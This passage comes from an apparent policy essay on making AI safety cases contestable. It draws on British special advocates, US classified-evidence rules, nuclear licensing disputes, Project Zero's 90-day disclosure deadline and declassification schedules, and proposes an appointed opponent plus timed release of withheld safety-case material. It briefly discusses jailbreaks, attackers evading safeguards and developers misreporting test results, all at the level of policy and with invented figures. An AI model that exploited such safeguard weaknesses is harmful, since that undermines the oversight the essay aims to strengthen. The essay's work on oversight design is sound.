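A few months later, Britain's highest court applied the same standard to control orders, which restricted where terrorism suspects could live and whom they could meet. Under *AF (No 3)* (2009), the government must give the suspect the gist of the allegations, even if doing so would damage national security. It can keep the details and sources secret, but if it won't disclose the gist, it can't rely on the evidence. Ministers later revoked the order against AF rather than disclose what the ruling required.

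Judges have applied the right to a gist when the state restricts someone's basic freedoms, but Ouseley reports that they have commonly held that it doesn't apply when a person sues the government under the 2013 act. In those cases the judge must still consider ordering a summary, but the summary can't contain anything that would damage national security.

### Canada and the United States

In *Charkaoui* (2007), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down the country's procedure for deporting suspected terrorists because it gave them no adequate way to know or answer secret evidence. Parliament responded in 2008 by creating special advocates on roughly the British model.

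Canada already had a more flexible arrangement. Lawyers for the committee that handled complaints about the intelligence service could keep questioning an excluded person after reading the secret evidence, as long as they didn't reveal it. This let them follow up on what they had read, but a careless question could have given away a source.

Canadian special advocates have taken part in at least one case that the government clearly lost. In 2009, after closed hearings, a Federal Court judge quashed the certificate against Hassan Almrei, a Syrian, and found that ministers and the intelligence service had breached their duty to be candid with the court.

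American criminal courts rely more on substitutes for secret evidence. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, prosecutors can ask to replace classified evidence with a summary, or with an admission of the facts it would tend to prove. The judge may allow this only if the defendant keeps substantially the same ability to make a defence. If no substitute is good enough and the government still refuses to disclose the evidence, the judge can dismiss the charges.

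The US court that approves intelligence surveillance normally hears only from the government. Since 2015 it has had a panel of outside advisers, and it normally has to appoint one of them when a case raises a new or significant legal question. The adviser does not represent the surveillance target.

| System | Who argues against the secret evidence | Contact with the excluded person after reading it | What the excluded person receives |
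|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, closed procedure | Special advocate | Generally only with the court's permission | A gist in some cases, otherwise whatever is safe to disclose |
| Canada, immigration security cases | Special advocate | Only with the judge's permission | A summary of the case |
| US, criminal trials | The defendant's own lawyer, if cleared | Yes, but without revealing classified details | Evidence, or a substitute that is nearly as useful |
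| US, surveillance court | Outside adviser, in some cases | None, since the adviser has no client | Usually nothing |

An adviser appointed only for new legal questions will probably miss factual mistakes. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The court had approved all four. Someone appointed to argue against an AI safety case would need to check its facts as well as its reasoning.

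### How well special advocates have worked

Courts received 54 applications for a closed procedure in the act's first five years and granted most of them. All but one of the damages claims settled, on confidential terms, and none went to a full trial. The figures therefore don't show how often special advocates changed the result.

Campaign Against Arms Trade, a campaign group, challenged the licensing of arms sales to Saudi Arabia and won in the Court of Appeal. Ouseley thought the group's success clearly depended on the closed material, because the court would otherwise have presumed that officials had acted properly. The case is a useful precedent for AI because the group contested a government decision on public-interest grounds and secret evidence helped it.

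Ouseley concluded that the act was broadly achieving its aims, and he saw no evidence that officials had invoked national security just to avoid embarrassment. But his terms of reference excluded whether closed procedures should exist at all, and the public can't read the closed judgments he partly relied on.

Ouseley also noticed that damages claims tended to settle after the advocates and the government had worked out what the government would have to disclose, but before it disclosed anything. Claimants therefore had to accept or reject an offer without knowing how strong the secret evidence was, although the advocates knew. He recommended letting the advocates attend settlement talks. Ministers refused in the UK Government's *Closed material procedure* (2024), arguing that the talks mostly concern open matters and take place in venues that are not secure enough.

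The advocates mainly complained that the government did not support them properly. Their pay scale had not changed since 2001. According to *Secret Justice* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2024), by the special advocate Angus McCullough, 25 advocates, most of those practising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, told the Attorney General in April 2024 that they could not in good conscience accept new appointments. McCullough distinguished the unfairness of any secret hearing from the additional, avoidable unfairness of neglecting the advocates.

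Ouseley saw the effects of this neglect when he visited the library of closed judgments. Special advocates need to know how judges have ruled on similar secret evidence, but the library held paper copies in a secure part of the Royal Courts of Justice, with no searchable index, and no advocate or judge had ever used it. While Parliament was debating the act, the government had said it intended to keep a searchable database of summaries.

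The advocates would gain from better pay and support, but they were turning down paid work to press their complaint. Ouseley, who rejected many other criticisms of the act, called the poor resourcing a "significant multi-faceted defect".

The government also tried to restrict what advocates said outside court. In *Secret Justice* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021), McCullough wrote that officials had objected to advocates publicly discussing closed procedures, although advocates had long given evidence to parliamentary committees. The government also tried to limit one group's contact with advocates, citing the risk of accidental disclosure. Ouseley had seen or heard no evidence that an advocate had ever accidentally disclosed secret material. This is moderately good evidence that a small group of vetted outsiders can keep secrets, though some leaks may go undetected.

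Parliament required the review to begin as soon as practicable after June 2018, but the government did not commission it until February 2021. The government published the review in November 2022 and responded on 29 May 2024. It promised a searchable database, more training and a secure office for advocates in Northern Ireland, but rejected four of the 20 recommendations. In *Washed-up*, McCullough (2024) expressed "profound disappointment" at the lack of firm dates and said that ministers had declined the advocates' repeated offers to discuss the reforms.

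Official statistics have also been a problem. McNamara, Lock and Hamzi (2014), in *Closed Material Proceedings Under the Justice and Security Act*, found that the government's first annual report was inconsistent with public information, and more material came to light after they pointed this out. Later reports were slow to appear. Ouseley thought a delay of six months might be at the far limits of what the act allowed, but the UK Government's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) came out a year after the period it covers.

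### The dispute over Diablo Canyon

Citizens' groups in the United States have tried to challenge nuclear licences on security grounds. The closest safety example is probably the series of disputes over Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power station on the Californian coast. In the 1970s a local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, wanted to contest the station's plan for preventing sabotage. In 1977 an appeal board of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ruled that an opponent could see the relevant parts of such a plan under a protective order, but that any expert had to show the technical competence to evaluate them before reading them.

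That condition keeps sensitive plans from people who couldn't use them to make a useful argument. But many people who know how to guard a reactor have worked for the industry or the government, and a volunteer group may struggle to find one willing to oppose a licence.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the station's owner applied to store used fuel there in dry casks. Mothers for Peace asked the NRC to assess the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on the casks. The NRC refused, arguing in part that it couldn't discuss the subject in public without revealing sensitive information. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that secrecy might limit what the NRC published but didn't excuse it from doing the analysis.

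The NRC then carried out the analysis, concluded that storing the fuel would have no significant environmental impact, and withheld some of the supporting material. Mothers for Peace asked for a closed hearing where its representatives could examine that material. The NRC refused again, and in 2011 the same appeals court ruled that neither environmental law nor the Atomic Energy Act entitled the group to such a hearing. Nearly a decade into the dispute, the group still could not test the analysis it had forced the NRC to carry out.

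In both disputes the group had to argue for access before it could argue about safety. An AI law could avoid this by giving an appointed opponent the right to read the restricted annex from the start.

### An appointed opponent for AI safety cases

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) proposed an adversarial process for AI. They recommended that regulators also consider a "risk case", in which other experts argue that the system is too dangerous, and compared this to putting the AI on trial. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming argument did something similar with their counter-cases. These ideas address one-sidedness more than secrecy, but the British rules suggest how an opponent could deal with both.

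**Appointment and pay.** Britain's special advocates depend on the government for money and facilities, even though they oppose its case. An AI developer should not have that control over the person appointed to argue against it. A regulator could charge developers a fee, as Britain's nuclear regulators do, and use it to pay opponents drawn from a standing panel. The developer could object to someone with a conflict of interest but not choose a replacement.

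The opponent would need to pass a background check and accept a duty of secrecy that covers the annex but leaves them free to describe how the developer treated them. In Britain, officials check before each appointment whether the advocate might reveal secrets from earlier cases when talking to the new client. A panel for AI safety cases would need a similar check because an opponent who had read one developer's annex might later be assigned to a competitor's case. With only a few frontier developers, a small panel could quickly run out of eligible people.

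A lawyer alone would probably miss most of the flaws in a misuse safety case. The opponent should have help from red-teamers and biologists, access to the safeguarded model, and the right to request missing records. British special advocates can ask for further searches of government files, but Ouseley found only one case in which they had called expert witnesses.

It also matters that the opponent's team uses different methods from the reviewer's. Take the earlier invented example, in which one safety case in five has a serious flaw and a reviewer finds it 70% of the time. After a clean review, the chance of a flaw is 7%. If an opponent would find half of the flaws that the reviewer misses, and also finds none, the chance falls to

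(0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.8) = 3.6%

If the opponent thinks much like the reviewer and would find only a tenth of the missed flaws, it falls only to 6.3%.

Outside experts should have a public gist of the secret argument that tells them enough to give the opponent useful objections, just as a detainee must know enough about the allegations to offer an alibi. A developer might publish: "We rely on evidence that attackers evade our safeguards at most 5% of the time, and on our judgement that a novice would need help for several weeks." A biologist could then write to the opponent about a step that takes only a few days, and the opponent could check whether the withheld threat models include it.

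The opponent would sometimes need to ask outsiders a question after reading the annex. The question might reveal what the annex contains, so a third party should check it first. The opponent could also send every panel of experts the same long list of questions, only a few of which matter to the case. Another option is the British practice of having a second advocate who hasn't yet read the secret material and so can talk freely.

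If a developer refuses to publish an adequate gist, it should lose the right to rely on the withheld evidence. In the earlier worked case, the developer's estimated risk without that evidence would be 20 times its tolerance. The developer must not be able to withdraw unfavourable evidence this way, since that would make its case look stronger. A rule like Britain's on concessions would let the decision-maker require the developer to accept the point that the withheld evidence supports.

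The opponent should keep a written list of each objection (or "defeater"), the developer's reply, and whether the reply settles the objection or leaves it unresolved. The public version can leave out details that would help attackers. The entries below are invented.

| Entry in the secret list | Entry in the public list | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The red team did not test one of the four platforms | The 5% evasion limit may not hold for every version of the product | Unresolved; could change the conclusion |
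| Monitoring staff review alerts more slowly at weekends | The response time may be longer than stated | Accepted; the developer has corrected its estimate |
| The testers may have recognised some of the filters from earlier work | The tests may not reflect a typical attacker | Answered; this would make the result pessimistic |

An opponent could try to win by raising a large number of objections. British officials blame some delays on excessive requests from special advocates, while the advocates say the government cites vague resource constraints to justify slow timetables. The opponent of an AI safety case should therefore have to name the claim that each objection would defeat and rank the objections by importance. The decision-maker could dismiss minor objections with a short written reason.

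The opponent and the developer should both argue before a **decision-maker** with the power to restrict the release. The European Commission's AI Office would be a reasonable candidate, since it already receives some developers' full reports and the Commission can restrict a model. California has no official who approves releases, so for now an opponent there could report to the developer's board, which should publish its answers to the objections. This would be a weaker check because the board has a stake in the release.

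Delay would be a problem in either place. Ouseley found that disclosure in a British closed case can take several months, which is too slow to keep up with AI releases. The opponent would have to start while the developer was still writing the safety case, keep working between releases and focus on what had changed.

### Where the comparison with courts fails

A special advocate protects a named person from the state. That person knows where he was on a given date and may know who would lie about him, so even a brief gist of the secret evidence can help him supply facts the government lacks. Outside experts don't have that kind of personal knowledge of an AI developer's safeguards. They know about biology, security or how people misuse similar products, and they may need a more detailed gist to say anything useful.

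An opponent appointed to challenge an AI safety case would also have no client. Almost everyone is exposed to the risk from a powerful model, but people disagree about how much risk to accept, and many would benefit from the model's release. A hospital that wants the model for research and a neighbour who fears a pandemic would give the opponent different instructions. The opponent should therefore leave the level of tolerable risk to a public process and argue only about whether the developer has shown that its model meets that level.

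Doubt also counts against the developer in a safety case, whereas in a criminal court reasonable doubt leads to acquittal. Courts use that rule because convicting an innocent person is considered worse than freeing a guilty one. In a safety case, an opponent who needs only to raise doubts could block a useful model by pointing to uncertainties that no developer could remove. The decision-maker would have to judge how likely each objection is to be right and how much harm would follow if it were, which is harder than judging whether the developer can answer it.

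A detainee who loses a closed hearing knows he has lost and can try to appeal, but people harmed by a misused model might never learn that an opponent had warned of the weakness.

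## When should withheld material be released?

Much withheld material becomes less dangerous as developers repair weaknesses, replace filters and retire models. Google's security researchers normally give a software maker 90 days before they publish a flaw. American officials can keep a document secret for 25 years, and sometimes much longer. If developers had to publish an opponent's secret objections after a time, people harmed by a misused model could at least learn that someone had warned of the weakness.

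### Ninety days to repair a flaw

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, including Google's own, and privately sends the details to the vendor. Under its *90+30 policy*, the vendor has 90 days to release a fix. If it does, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the fix. A flaw fixed on day 47 therefore becomes public on day 77. If there is no fix, the team publishes on day 90. A vendor that needs up to 14 more days can ask for a grace period, which moves publication to day 120. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90.

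Google Project Zero (2019) reports the results in an FAQ that it updated in July 2025. Since the team introduced the grace period in February 2015, vendors had fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws (85%) within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. The team published the remaining 60 without a fix. Google had extended the deadline in only ten cases, including the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, which stayed secret for 216 days.

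For more than a decade before Project Zero, Google's researchers let vendors choose when flaws were made public. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Under Project Zero's 90-day deadlines, one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These are the team's own examples, and vendors may have had other reasons to improve, but a company has a reason to hurry if it knows its flaw will be public in 90 days.

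In July 2025 the team also began publishing a notice of a flaw within about a week of reporting it to the vendor. According to Willis (2025), the notice names the vendor, the product and the deadline but gives no technical details. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about this. A notice that doesn't say how serious a flaw is could cause needless alarm, and Google competes with some of the companies it names.

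Google Project Zero's public list, *Reporting Transparency*, suggests that the team applies the 90-day deadline to Google's own products too. By 3 November 2026, the deadline had passed for 46 of the flaws reported that year. Vendors had fixed or closed 37 of them in time and three slightly late. Six were still open, and five of those were in Google's Android and Pixel products.

AI bounty programmes give the people who find flaws much weaker rights, since Anthropic's terms set no deadline after which finders can publish and keep them bound to secrecy even after a repair. Project Zero's rules would need some changes for AI, though. The team argues that publishing an unfixed flaw seldom helps attackers much, because they usually still have to build the rest of the attack. But a universal jailbreak may work on its own. The finder could reasonably wait 90 days before announcing that a jailbreak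 exists and how serious it is, and keep the method secret until the developer has fixed the weakness.

### How American secrets expire

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for classified national security information. An official who classifies a document must choose a date or event that will end its secrecy. If the official can't determine an earlier date or event, the default is ten years, or up to 25 if the information is sensitive enough. The document must normally include the classifier's identity and a brief reason for the classification. If only a small part is secret, the official should put that part in a separate addendum where practicable, like a restricted annex.

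Records of permanent historical value lose their classification automatically at 25 years, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. Agencies therefore have to look before then for anything they want to keep secret. They can exempt specific information on nine grounds. Some depend on whether the information is still useful to an enemy, for example because it would reveal an intelligence method in current use or a current vulnerability in an important system. Another covers information that would help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Most exempt records open at 50 years, but the key design concepts of such weapons can stay secret for longer.

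People who don't want to wait can ask an agency to review a document early. If it refuses, they can eventually appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which has a good record of releasing documents but is very slow. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) says that the panel decided 14 appeals that year and had about 1,200 waiting. At that rate it would need more than 80 years to decide them all, although it also closed 44 appeals without a ruling. The backlog was 221 in 2010, according to ISCAP (2019). The Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* explains that more than half of the cases exist because an agency missed its own time limit.

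The 14 appeals covered 33 documents. The panel released 20 in full, including papers about American involvement in Laos in 1961 that the government had withheld completely, and released parts of another six. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) reports a similar pattern for the panel's first two decades, when it released additional material from over 1,800 of some 2,400 documents. So agencies often keep secrets for longer than they need to. The figures probably exaggerate how often, because people appeal the decisions they think they can overturn. They also don't show that the original decisions were wrong, since a paper that was dangerous to release in 1961 may be harmless now.

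The oversight office's inspections are weaker evidence of excessive secrecy. The office found errors in 34% of the 161 classified documents it checked, but the most common error was a missing list of sources.

Even a public inquiry can struggle to get its evidence released. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) says that 17 interview transcripts and a summary of intelligence briefings from the 9/11 Commission's records are still classified after more than two decades, against the commission's stated wishes.

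These time limits are far too long for AI, but they may still apply to some of it. In June 2026 the White House ordered agencies to develop a classified process for assessing AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. If the usual rules apply to the results, the public could wait ten years to learn how a model performed, even if its developer withdrew it after one year.

### Secrecy that lapses unless someone renews it

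A sunset clause ends a restriction on a set date unless someone extends it. The American order contains several rules of this kind. An agency that wants to keep information secret past 25 years must apply at least a year ahead. It must describe the information, explain why it needs protection and propose a new date or a verifiable event for its release. The appeals panel can refuse. A record can stay secret past 75 years only if the agency applies again and the panel formally approves.

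Some records contain another agency's secrets. The National Declassification Center sends these records to that agency, which loses its claim to secrecy if it doesn't decide within a year.

A sunset clause makes delay work against the agency instead of the person who requested the document. The document stays secret while an appeal sits in the backlog, but a sunset clause releases it unless the agency acts, which gives the agency a reason to answer. An AI developer under such a rule would have to reread each withheld passage and defend it again to keep it secret. For many passages, particularly commercial ones about an old model, it might decide this wasn't worth the trouble.

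But a busy official may renew the secrecy of every item with the same stock sentence. To prevent this, the rules could require the developer to persuade the outside reviewer who read the annex that each renewal is justified. If a deadline is missed, trade secrets can be published automatically. For material that could help attackers, the decision should instead pass to the reviewer or a regulator, because automatic publication could release a working attack.

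### Choosing between a date and an event

If withheld material must be released on a fixed date, anyone can check whether the date has passed, and the developer can't postpone it by redefining a word. However, nobody writing a safety case knows how long a weakness will remain usable. Two years would be too long to withhold details of a weakness that the developer repairs in a week, and too short if nobody knows how to repair it.

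An event follows the danger more closely, but someone has to decide that it has happened, and the developer may prefer that it never does. Four events are likely to matter for a misuse safety case:

- **The developer repairs the weakness.** A tester from outside the company should confirm that the repair works on every platform and in every model that had the weakness. For a downloadable model, that may never be possible.
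- **The developer replaces the safeguard.** The new filter may have much in common with the old one, so a new version number isn't enough.
- **The developer retires the model.** This is the easiest event to observe but often the least informative, because the successor may use the same safeguards.
- **Equivalent information becomes public.** A redaction protects little if researchers have already published the same facts. But by releasing its own version, a developer may confirm which of several rumours is true.

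Under the American order, some information about foreign nuclear programmes normally becomes public when the government releases comparable information about its own programme, but a leak does not automatically declassify anything. An AI developer could likewise have a reviewer check, after a leak, whether the leaked text matches the withheld material and whether confirming the match would help attackers.

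At Project Zero, a fix triggers publication, and a deadline limits how long the team will wait for one. A safety case could use an event to trigger release and a date to force a review. The table lists suggested rules for each kind of material.

| Withheld material | What should trigger its release | Review if still secret |
|---|---|---|
| Argument structure and risk thresholds | Nothing, since the developer should seldom withhold them at all | Immediately |
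| Capability results | The model retires, or freely available models can do the same | Every 6 months |
| Safeguard design | No model still in use relies on it | Every 12 months |
| Test results | For success rates, the next full test; for records of successful attacks, a confirmed repair | Every 6 months |
| Residual weaknesses | 30 days after an outside tester confirms the repair everywhere | Every 3 months |
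| Response plans | For past response times, the end of each year; for alarm triggers, their replacement | Every 12 months |

The intervals are only suggestions. Residual weaknesses need the most frequent review because the developer may be able to fix them quickly, and may work harder to do so if it has to explain every three months why they are still open.

The developer would use the 30-day delay to look for variants of the attack that the repair missed. In software, the delay gives users time to install a repair, but users of a hosted model don't have to install anything.

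### A model retired after nine months

Suppose a developer releases a model called A and retires it nine months later. Its successor, B, has a new underlying model but the same filter design and monitoring. The developer withheld eight passages from A's safety case and releases material in quarterly batches. (The example is invented, but it uses the earlier worked case, in which a reviewer confirmed that attackers evade the safeguards at most 5% of the time.)

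| Passage withheld from A's safety case | Situation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A weakness in one platform's account checks | Repaired in month 4; outside tester confirmed it | Release in month 6 |
| A's scores on biology tests | B is more capable, so A's scores reveal little about it | Release in month 9 |
| A's measured evasion rate, 2% | Public already knows that it is at most 5% | Release in month 9 |
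| How much computing A's training took | Commercial secret that loses value with age | Release in month 24 |
| The biology test questions | Developer uses them to test B | Withhold; review in month 15 |
| Filter settings and alarm triggers | B uses them | Withhold until replaced |
| A weakness in the filter design | No repair exists, and B shares it | Withhold details until repaired |
| Routes to a biological weapon | Danger doesn't depend on A | Withhold; specialists review yearly |

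The developer can therefore publish three of the eight passages by the time A retires, and a fourth later. Releasing the whole annex when A retired would have exposed B's filter settings and a weakness that can still be exploited. If the developer had to withhold the whole annex until no part of it was dangerous, all eight passages might have stayed secret indefinitely.

Whether to release the evasion rate is the least obvious decision. B uses the same filter design, so attackers who see A's rate will guess that B's is also about 2%. But they already know that A's rate was at most 5%, so they would learn only that the filter is stronger than it had to be. The developer should still check that nobody can combine the rate with other figures to work out which platform is weakest.

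The release schedule can itself reveal sensitive information. If the developer publishes one of A's two weaknesses and lists the other as "withheld until repaired", attackers learn that B probably has the withheld weakness too. The public list should therefore use the same label for every passage that remains secret and not state how many are weaknesses. The reviewer can keep the detailed list and check that the developer follows it.

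The routes to a weapon may never be safe to publish. The yearly review is still useful, because specialists may find that a textbook already describes one of the steps, or that the developer can state an assumption more generally than it first thought.

### What late release can achieve

Publishing A's evasion rate in month 9 can't protect anyone from A, because by then A has been publicly available for its entire deployment. If the safety case was wrong, the harm may already have happened.

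Releasing A's records can still affect B. A successor often inherits its predecessor's assumptions and filters. The records might show, as in the earlier worked case, that there were 600 serious misuse attempts a year instead of the published 200, which put the risk above the developer's tolerance. If B's safety case still uses 200, critics can demand a correction while people are using B.

Late release also lets readers check whether people were honest. They can compare the released figure with what the developer said at the time, and the released passage with the reason given for withholding it. If a passage withheld for "public safety" turns out to contain only an embarrassing test result, readers will trust the developer's other labels less. They can also check the reviewer. A released rate of 7% would show that the reviewer was wrong to confirm that the rate was at most 5%.

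A developer that expects scheduled release has more reason to be honest from the start. Suppose that exaggerating its test results would be worth $10 million to a developer, and that it has a 5% chance of being caught. Being caught would have to cost it more than $200 million to make the exaggeration unprofitable. If scheduled release raised the chance to 50%, a cost of just over $20 million would be enough. Both figures are far above California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, so most of the deterrent would have to come from lost customers, lawsuits and damage to the developer's reputation.

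The deterrent weakens if release comes too late. Executives may not worry much about a document that will appear in 25 years, when most of them will have retired. Five years would be a sensible outer limit for most test results and commercial details, because many of the people responsible would still be working in the field. The American state laws make developers keep redacted text for that long, but don't require publication afterwards.

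If material is scheduled for release in two years, engineers may write down fewer of their doubts because they know outsiders will read them. That would make the safety case harder to review now, though the size of the effect is hard to measure. A developer could reduce it by promising not to publish the names of junior staff. The reviewer could also interview engineers instead of relying on documents.

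The release schedule must also remain in force if the developer goes bankrupt, or if a new owner decides that it isn't bound by its predecessor's promise. If the reviewer holds a sealed copy of the annex and the contract includes the schedule, the reviewer can publish each passage when it is due.
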